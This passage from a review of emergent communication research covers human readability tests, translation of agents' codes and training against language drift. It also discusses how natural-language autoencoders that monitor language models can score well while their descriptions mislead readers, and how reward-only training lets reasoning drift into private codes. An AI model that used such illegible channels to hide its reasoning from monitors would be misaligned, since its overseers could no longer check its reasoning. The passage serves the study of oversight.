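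Finally, the readers should not share the agents' training. An experiment in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The sender was GPT-4o, which processes both images and text. It saw ten computer-generated flags and described one, either in up to five words of ordinary English or in a single word of a concise language it had just invented for those flags. Fifteen people and four models then tried to pick the right flag without seeing the sender's dictionary.

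| Reader | Ordinary English, five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of the four models | 80% | 47% |

People could often read the invented words, with accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. Many of these words combine existing ones, such as "Lionblade", which GPT-4o used for a real flag showing a lion holding a sword. Others, such as "zorp" for a matte cylinder, give a stranger no clue to their meaning. The researchers also tested GPT-4o receivers that were not told the sender was using an invented language. They were less accurate than receivers that were told, by about 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and 30 to 40 points for scenes of geometric objects.

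The messages also shrank from five words to one, so the drop from 85% to 43% can't be attributed to invention alone. The comparison between readers is more useful. GPT-4o's lead over people grew from 12 points to 28, while two of the other models scored 47% and 48% on the invented words, close to the people's score. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at the task or better at decoding messages from a similar model. In either case, a researcher who used only GPT-4o as the outsider would overestimate how well people could read the language.

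*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) reports a test that falls between first-sight reading and learning. The agents' messages were points on a plane, one for each of ten classes of photograph. People saw eight of the points with English labels and then one of the other two without a label. They had to match this point to a photograph, choosing between photographs from the two unlabeled classes, and were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well (66%) with a map based on a language model's representations of the class names.

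The position of a single point is arbitrary, since the agents could have rotated the whole map, but people could use its distance from the labelled points. People always had to choose between an animal and a vehicle, though, and the agents had earned partial credit for confusing one animal with another or one vehicle with another. The result therefore mainly shows that people could tell animals from vehicles.

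### Learning through use

An outsider who can't read a code may still learn it by using it with a partner. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models, and 15 mixed pairs. All started with nonsense labels, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. They practised the labels for 15 of the 27 pictures, then played a game in which they took turns sending a label and picking the matching picture from four candidates. They could change the labels as they played.

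People found the starting vocabulary hard. After two rounds of practice, they matched labels to pictures correctly 47% of the time and could write only 10% of the labels from memory. The models had the vocabulary in their prompts and matched correctly 97% of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether people or models learn better.

During the game, the human pairs improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth. The pairs of models coordinated in the first round and did not improve after that. The mixed pairs succeeded 66% of the time and finished below both other groups, though Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that these pairs might have improved with more rounds.

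The groups also developed different vocabularies. Unique labels made up 84% of the human pairs' labels but only 62% of the model pairs' labels, which were also longer. When one label covers several pictures, the receiver has to use the other candidates to work out which picture the sender means. The mixed pairs' labels were closer to the human ones in length and variety.

This similarity does not show that a third person could read the mixed pairs' labels, since two vocabularies can be equally short and varied without sharing a word. In the human pairs, some people repeated a label to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The repetition is iconic, so a stranger might guess that there are two of something, but "pufe" gives no hint that they are green.

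Pairs that start with ordinary English can also develop messages that depend on their shared history. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to shorten its descriptions during a game, as people do. In simulated games, the sender produced four descriptions of an image at a time. Training favoured the shortest description that a receiver model understood over any that was longer or led to a wrong choice. People then played as receivers for 20 rounds, with each of four images as the target five times. They saw the right answer after every guess, so this was a test of learning.

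Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Training for success alone led to higher accuracy but much longer messages, while training for brevity alone reduced a simulated receiver's accuracy almost to chance.

People also responded faster to the model that had learned to shorten its messages than to models that had not. Vaduguru and colleagues take this as evidence that the conventions made the messages easier to interpret. Shorter messages also take less time to read, which may explain some of the difference, because the researchers measured the time from when a message appeared to when the person clicked.

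In one tangram game, the sender at first mentioned a "triangle tail" and later left it out without causing mistakes. A newcomer might have needed that detail. To measure how much the short messages depend on the pair's history, a researcher would have to show them to people who had missed the earlier rounds.

Sometimes a newcomer cannot learn a code even though its users never fail. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, two agents took turns as sender and receiver, and the sender never saw what the receiver did. The pairs always reached the best possible score, but in some pairs the receiver's correct action differed from the one the sender would have taken on receiving the same signal.

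This can happen because each agent stores what it learns as a sender separately from what it learns as a receiver. A signal might mean one state when the first agent sends it and another when the second does. The two agents understand each other perfectly, but a third agent that hears the signal from both cannot find a single meaning for it. Pairs with such mismatched meanings could not coordinate successfully with a newcomer in 10,000 further rounds. Shared meanings reliably emerged when at least three agents had all played with one another from the start. A researcher who collects messages for a learner or a translator should therefore record who sent each one.

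### Translating an unfamiliar code

Translators usually learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but such pairs don't exist for a code that agents have just invented. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, propose that a message and an English phrase have the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker sees. They measure the quality of a translation from message z to phrase z′ as

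q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z) ‖ β(z′))],

where β(z) is the set of probabilities that a listener should give to the speaker's possible observations after receiving z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The average is over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

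They decided against choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, because such a phrase can be false. In their example, one language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many" to describe the number of sides. The listener must pull one of two levers depending on the shape's size. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but only "few" happens to make the listener pull the right lever. A translator that aimed only at success in the game would therefore choose "few" and give the listener a false belief about the shape.

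Andreas and colleagues prove that matching beliefs usually reduces performance only slightly. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, if q is at most δ, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2δ) in average reward. With δ = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. The measure ignores the form of the messages, so an arbitrary code can have translations as good as those of an iconic one.

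*Concept-Best-Matching* builds such a dictionary one word at a time. It counts how often each of the agents' words occurs with each human concept, such as "red" or "triangle", and then finds the one-to-one pairing that covers the most word uses. The score is roughly the share of uses that fit this pairing. If the sender uses a word 80 times for red and 20 times for circles, and the algorithm pairs it with "red", the 20 uses for circles lower the score.

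The agents had to communicate which objects in a set followed a rule, such as being red. One dataset had 17 concepts and the other had 50, and each rule used either one concept or four. In one type of channel, each word came from a fixed list with one entry per concept. In the other, each word was a short string of binary digits, which allowed more words than there were concepts.

| Concepts in the dataset | Concepts in each rule | Channel | Game accuracy | Topographic similarity | Match score | Concepts without a word |
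|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | List | 84% | 0.44 | 0.62 | 25% |
| 17 | 1 | Binary | 87% | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 17 | 4 | List | 78% | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1% |
| 17 | 4 | Binary | 83% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | List | 86% | 0.45 | 0.38 | 55% |
| 50 | 1 | Binary | 92% | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 50 | 4 | List | 63% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 28% |
| 50 | 4 | Binary | 77% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0% |

The code with the highest match score, 0.73, had the lowest topographic similarity, so a low similarity score does not mean a code is hard to translate. The agents in the last row did fairly well, although even the best word-by-word dictionary for their code is right less than a quarter of the time. Such a code may still describe concepts that people recognise, because a word's meaning may depend on the words around it.

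The method requires a complete list of the relevant concepts. It also uses the most favourable pairing, so even random messages would score above zero. The score therefore needs the same shuffled baseline as purity.

Levy and colleagues translated whole messages into English without a list of concepts or any matched examples. Their translator learned first from English text, then from the agents' messages and a separate collection of image captions. They trained it by having it translate in one direction and then back. They compared each translation with five captions people had written for the same photograph and counted only the best match.

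Translations of the agents' messages were scored with BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored 9.2 for agents trained with distractors from nine other categories, 7.4 for distractors from the same category, and 6.1 for distractors from the same broad category. These scores are low, but the method scored only 5.7 on Chinese captions, for which it had less data. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07.

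This baseline shows that training made the messages translatable. Comparing each translation with the captions of other photographs would be a stricter control, because a fluent sentence about a common scene partly matches many captions. Translators can also add details missing from the messages. One translation ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the translator was padding its sentences to the usual length of a caption.

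The photographs whose messages translated well also differed between training runs, and the correlation in translation quality between runs was close to zero. The researchers take this as evidence that each run produced its own language, though randomness in the translator could also have contributed. Translation can therefore make several such languages readable even if the agents that use them would not understand one another.

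### When the messages are already in English

Agents trained together could come to use English words in unusual ways, so their messages may need translation even when they are in English. Denamganaï examined this possibility in October 2026 using natural language autoencoders, the paired networks mentioned earlier, which are meant to help people monitor language models. The describer writes a short English text about an activation, a list of thousands of numbers from inside a language model. The reconstructor then has to rebuild those numbers from the text.

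A relabelling that both networks share, such as swapping "copyright" and "trademark", leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, and the proof is short. Let D be the describer, R the reconstructor, and σ any relabelling that gives each possible text a different replacement. If the describer applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ D) = R ∘ D.

Every reconstruction score depends only on this combined process, so the relabelling changes none of them. An outside reader does not undo the relabelling, and Denamganaï proves that such a reader scores exactly as if the text had stayed the same and the reader had interpreted it through σ. A random relabelling would make the text useless to the reader without changing the reconstruction score.

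No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that people will understand the text correctly. The proof does not show that training leads to such relabellings. The describer starts by imitating English explanations, so legibility and reconstruction might still go together in practice. However, Denamganaï cites an experiment in which a describer that started from implausible explanations reached almost the same reconstruction score as a standard one (0.68 against 0.70). A language model classified only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard describer.

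Denamganaï used conversations between people and chatbots to measure what readers can learn from the descriptions. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false ones that changed one or two claims, for instance replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". A reader's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 50%. A separate, easier test replaced the false accounts with true accounts of other conversations.

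The main readers were a language model, standing in for a person, and two reconstructors. A reconstructor converts the description and each account into numbers and picks the account whose numbers are closest to the description's. One reconstructor had trained with the describer, and the other came from a system built for a different model. The table gives the results for 96 conversations with the model Qwen2.5-7B.

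| Reader | Finding the right conversation | True against false accounts | The same, with shuffled evidence | Gain | Gain when the true account is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, reading the conversation itself | 97% | 99.9% | 60% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language model, reading the description | 86% | 62% | 56% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor trained with the describer | 79% | 53% | 42% | 18% | 2% |
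| Reconstructor from the other system | 81% | 45% | 32% | 18% | 7% |

Readers could usually identify the conversation from the descriptions, but the descriptions did little to help them tell a true account from a similar false one. For the second model, Gemma-3-12B, the language model's gain from the descriptions was higher, at about 25%, but still far below its gain from the conversation.

The shuffled evidence changes how one should read several of these scores. The outside reconstructor scored 45% with the right descriptions and only 32% with descriptions of other conversations, so the right description did help, even though 45% looks worse than guessing. When Denamganaï reworded the true account, its score rose to 72%, but shuffled descriptions gave 70%. Neither reconstructor's gain over shuffled descriptions was then statistically distinguishable from zero, which suggests that both had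 relied mostly on the wording of the true account.

Comparing the two reconstructors tests whether the describer shares a private code with its partner, the reconstructor it trained with. If the describer and its partner had agreed on unusual meanings, the partner should have gained more from the descriptions than the outsider did. For Qwen, the difference was close to zero. For Gemma, the partner gained 12 percentage points more than the outsider on the original wording, which suggests some shared conventions. On reworded accounts, it gained 18 points less than the outsider, and Denamganaï has no explanation for this reversal. Private conventions may have made Gemma's descriptions harder for outsiders to read, but they cannot be the main problem, because even the describers' own partners could barely tell true accounts from false ones.

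A second experiment tested for information that a reader of the conversation could not look up. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and readers had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. Denamganaï checked this by asking each question again without the hint. Since the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, a reader who knew the subject could have done well without learning anything about the model. The analysis therefore included sets of questions in which every hint was wrong.

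A simple classifier could partly tell from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. Given one case where it had and one where it had not, the classifier ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma. But none of the descriptions mentioned a hint, and no reader gained more than 8% from them.

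## Changing the training to favour grounded signals

When agents fail a test, a researcher can change their training to address that failure and then test them again. If the messages contain too little about the objects, the sender may need a task that forces it to describe what it sees. If agents understand only their own partners, they may need to train with more partners. If people cannot read the messages, the researcher may have to include a human language in the training.

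The main mistake to avoid is judging a change in training by a test that the change directly optimises. Suppose a pair of agents has a holistic code for the red and blue circles and squares, and the researcher adds topographic similarity to its reward. If training works, the pair will end up with one of the eight compositional codes and a perfect score. But its agents will still, on average, do no better than chance with strangers, and the first letter may still depend on a corner pixel. Similarly, the alignment penalty of Kouwenhoven and colleagues kept every alignment score high but did not improve accuracy on Winoground.

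### Making the sender rebuild what it sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, had each sender rebuild its own input from its message, a task that reconstruction games give to the receiver. One part of the agent's network turns an image into 128 numbers, φ, and a second part compresses these into a message. A third part, the decoder, then tries to recover the numbers from the message, and training reduces the error

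‖φ − φ̂‖²,

where φ̂ is the decoder's attempt. The game's reward does not train the part that writes messages. It only teaches agents how to act on what they see and on the messages they receive.

The researchers tried this in three games. In the first, two agents each saw a photograph from one of ten classes and had to tell the other which class it was. In the second, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents searched a grid for a green square, and the score was the number of steps they needed, so lower is better.

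| How agents learned to write messages | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| From the game's reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| From the reward, with incentives to signal and listen | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| By rebuilding their own observations | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

When Lin and colleagues also trained the messages on the game's reward, performance fell in the first two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suggest that the reward is too loosely related to what the sender sees and pulls the network in conflicting directions.

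A sender trained this way will almost inevitably produce messages that carry information about its observations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method directly optimises this property, known as positive signalling, so high mutual information between images and messages would be weak evidence of success. They therefore also measured how much the agents gained from having a channel. The gain was 0.27 in the photograph game and 0.81 in the door game, so receivers were using the messages.

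The method favours a grounded meaning but, like a reconstruction game, leaves the form arbitrary. Each agent learns its own code with its own decoder, so agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things", as Lin and colleagues note. Agents can learn their partners' codes during training, but an agent that had not trained with them would have had no chance to do so. The messages also preserve only what the first part of the network kept from the image, and agents send this information whether or not their partner needs it.

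### Training with many partners

If a private code develops because two agents adapt only to each other, training them with many partners might prevent it. Some evidence from people supports this. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* describes an experiment in which larger groups of people playing a communication game developed simpler and more consistent languages.

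*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) did not find the same effect in neural networks. The study trained up to 50 senders and 50 receivers, paired at random, and tested whether receivers could find a photograph among 1,024.

| Training | Faces | Photographs of many kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
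| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Adding more partners did not consistently improve results on its own. Results improved when senders also spent some training steps copying the most successful of a few randomly chosen senders, though the best single pair still did better on the second set of photographs.

Chaabouni and colleagues also show why accuracy in the training game is a poor way to choose between protocols. They took single pairs trained on photographs of many kinds of object and tested them on faces without further training. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs that differed by only 0.23 percentage points on the original photographs scored 28% and 68% on faces.

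The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes two other studies that tried to recover the effect of group size. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* made agents learn at different speeds. When all agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did not develop more structured languages. When speeds varied, increasing the population from 2 senders and 2 receivers to 20 of each raised topographic similarity by 22% on average, and the senders' messages became more alike.

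This is probably because a slow-learning receiver rewards a sender for being easy to learn from. If the receiver learns much faster than the sender, it can master almost any code that gives each object its own message, so the sender gains little from being systematic. A larger population is more likely to include some very slow receivers and fast senders. But the largest populations scored below the best populations of two senders and two receivers, in which the researchers had set the learning speeds directly. Researchers who only want structure may therefore find it simpler to adjust learning speeds than to add agents.

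### Stopping receivers from learning every code

*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) explains why more partners need not lead to a shared language. In the usual set-up, every receiver trains on messages from several senders, so it can learn all their codes. Suppose two senders describe the four coloured shapes with three letters instead of two. One starts every message with "a" and the other with "b", and they use different codes for the remaining two letters. A receiver that has trained with both can tell from the first letter which code to apply and will always be right, so the senders have no reason to agree on a single code.

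Michel and colleagues prevented this by treating one sender and one receiver as a single agent. Each receiver learns only from its own sender's messages, but each sender also earns rewards when its neighbours' receivers understand it. Sender i therefore maximises the average, over itself and its neighbours j, of

E[R(x, ρⱼ(m))],

where m is its message about object x, ρⱼ is the receiver of agent j, and R is the reward. Since ρⱼ has learned only sender j's code, sender i can succeed with it only by using messages in a similar way.

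To test this, they arranged 20 agents in a ring and trained each with its two neighbours. They then paired agents that had never played together.

| Inputs | Training | Training partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Usual | 97.1% | 5.4% |
| Photographs | Receivers learn only from their own sender | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Lists of attributes | Usual | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Lists of attributes | Receivers learn only from their own sender | 99.8% | 40.4% |

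With photographs, even agents on opposite sides of the ring understood each other about 95% of the time. With attributes, the result was much weaker and varied widely between pairs. In a separate experiment where everyone played with everyone, the changed training gave a topographic similarity about 0.10 higher with 20 agents than with 5. Under the usual training, population size made hardly any difference. Letting receivers learn from other senders even a tenth of the time reduced topographic similarity.

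These results explain much of the conflict between the studies, since Chaabouni and colleagues let each receiver adapt to all the senders it met. However, the "new partners" belonged to the same ring, where a chain of neighbours connected every pair, so their success shows that a code had spread through the community. Testing whether the code depends on agreement within that community would require receivers from a separately trained ring.

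### Conventions among up to 1,000 agents

In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), the agents use the same weights for sending and receiving. In each round, two agents from the population see the same scene, such as ten photographs of faces, and the sender names the target with one of 100 symbols. The receiver then learns to choose the target. It also learns to produce the symbol the sender used, a step the researchers call imitation.

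They measure conventionality as the probability that two randomly chosen agents would use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. If u(w) of the N agents use symbol w, this is

Σ u(w) × (u(w) − 1) / (N × (N − 1)), summed over all symbols.

If seven of ten agents use one symbol and three use another, for example, conventionality is (42 + 6) / 90, or 53%.

| Population of ten | Faces, success | Faces, conventionality | Everyday scenes, success | Everyday scenes, conventionality |
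|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take both roles, with imitation | 97% | 83% | 99.6% | 94% |
| Agents take both roles, no imitation | 99% | 68% | 99% | 54% |
| Five only send, five only receive | 89% | 14% | 98% | 2% |

In the last row, receivers had learned each sender's separate code, as the analysis by Michel and colleagues would predict.

Imitation trains agents to use the same symbol in the same scene, which is almost exactly what conventionality measures. The difference between the first two rows is therefore not strong evidence of a better language. The difference between the last two is more convincing because neither population was trained to imitate. In a separate test by Toquebiau and colleagues, a newly created agent joined a population of 100 and learned to understand its language for colours. The agent needed about 10,000 rounds on average when the population had trained without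 imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had its highest weight. In the face game, that weight raised conventionality to 87% but reduced success to 89%.

The conventions also spread through much larger groups. With everyday scenes and the same average number of rounds per agent, conventionality was 91% for 10 agents and 92% for 1,000, while success fell from 99% to 96%.

There is less evidence that the meanings were grounded. People had labelled the faces in the collection with features such as "smiling" and "wearing hat", but the agents never saw these labels. Toquebiau and colleagues recorded 100,000 rounds with new photographs and checked which labels were more common among the targets for each symbol than among the distractors. One symbol was associated with smiling, youth and blond hair, and another with men, grey hair and older age. So the symbols followed differences that people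 can see, but each covered several related features.

The labels cannot show which feature the agents relied on. The researchers acknowledge that symbols might also reflect background colour, head position or lighting. All the agents processed the same ten photographs with the same pretrained vision network, so they could all have relied on the same obscure feature. Changing one feature of a face at a time would be a better test. The populations reached shared conventions whose meanings were at least partly grounded, but the form of the symbols remained arbitrary.

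### Changing how agents see

Agents can only agree on a feature if their vision networks make it easy to detect. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) changed these networks before the game began in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*. The pictures in the game showed 64 kinds of object, which differed in colour, size and shape. The sender and receiver saw different pictures of the target, so they could not identify it by, for example, the colour of the wall behind it.

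A network learning to classify these objects normally gets a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. To make a network more sensitive to colour, Ohmer and colleagues gave a red object's own class a target of 0.4 and divided the remaining 0.6 equally among the 15 other kinds of red object. The network then represented red objects as more alike. The researchers did the same for size and shape, and trained another network on all three kinds of similarity.

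The messages changed accordingly. The researchers measured how much of the uncertainty about a feature a message removed, where 1 means all of it. The average was 0.87 for the feature that the agents' vision emphasised and 0.47 for the others. Agents with ordinary networks communicated mostly about colour, probably because images supply colour directly as separate red, green and blue values. A colour code may therefore result from a bias of the network instead of from the game.

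Emphasising a single feature made the agents less successful, but emphasising all three helped a little. Success rose from 95.9% with ordinary networks to 96.8%, and the average share of uncertainty removed rose from 0.68 to 0.74. If only one partner had the improved vision, the messages were again mostly about colour. In other games, where one of the three features did not matter, agents did best with vision that emphasised the other two.

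This method requires the researcher to know which features matter. Measures based on the same three features will tend to favour the trained agents, and they cannot detect anything else the messages depend on. Using matched pictures to test features left out of the vision training would be a more independent check.

Communication can also change vision. When Ohmer and colleagues let the vision networks keep learning during the game, the partners' representations of objects became more similar. Ordinary networks also became better at representing all three features, but only if they were still trained to classify objects. Without that training, the game did not improve their representations overall.

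### Keeping messages close to human language

None of these changes ensures that people can read the messages. Lazaridou and colleagues addressed this in their 2016 photograph game by training the sender on English labels between rounds. Later researchers often started with agents already trained on a human language, but further training can cause language drift, in which the agents' words move away from their usual form or meaning.

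*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied this with two translation networks. The first translated French captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. After training separately, the networks trained together, and the first earned a reward when its English helped the second produce the correct German. The researchers used human English translations of the captions only for testing. The table gives BLEU scores.

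| Training | English, compared with human translations | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Rewarding only the German improved the German but made the English much worse. A reward for sentences to which an English language model assigns high probability restored much of the English, but this reward depends only on form. As Lee and colleagues point out, a fluent sentence about democracy would earn it even if the caption were about elephants. They therefore added a reward for English that a separate network could match to the right picture. A fluency score would have been a poor test of these changes because one of them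 optimises fluency. Comparison with human translations was a better test because it also depends on whether the words have the right meaning.

Agents that start with human words may not keep the words' meanings. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), agents learned people's colour words and then used them in a game. Their vocabularies became more human-like in some general ways, such as adapting to context, but in every condition the words moved further from the colours people use them for. Measures of how a vocabulary is organised could miss this shift completely.

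An alternative is to keep training agents on human language while they learn to cooperate. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to act and to produce and understand natural-language descriptions of what they observed. These agents outperformed agents that invented their own signals, and they worked better with new partners and with people. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) pursued the same aim by combining natural language with training in populations.

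Drift can also occur when a single language model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine training that rewards only a correct answer. They define drift as

E[KL(P ‖ π)],

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce for a given prompt, and π is the model's. Because the reward ignores the reasoning, two models can earn the same reward even if one reasons in plain English and the other in a private code. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed set of written examples does.

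Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, because a change in answers can change what the reasoning means. The best possible model would always give the most likely answer, while people sometimes give others, so its drift would be infinite even if it reasoned in ordinary English. The proof therefore does not show that keeping reasoning readable must lower the reward, and Sullivan and Koller do not establish how much a practical limit would lower it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the rewards that kept the English readable also improved the German.

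Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that drift is greater when a task requires behaviour the original model could not produce. Models trained in separate runs from the same starting model and data also developed different ways of writing. One model might therefore be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both had trained on the same tasks.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing words regularly after training. Agents apply a term to the same events and may rely on it only if their disagreement stays below a set limit. They repeat the test to detect drift, and can renegotiate terms that fail. Restricting agents to approved terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But the procedure selects terms that agents agree on, and this agreement cannot show that people would understand them.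 If every agent used "red" for pictures with a bright corner pixel, the word would pass the test. To detect this, a researcher would have to include people in the test and use matched pictures.
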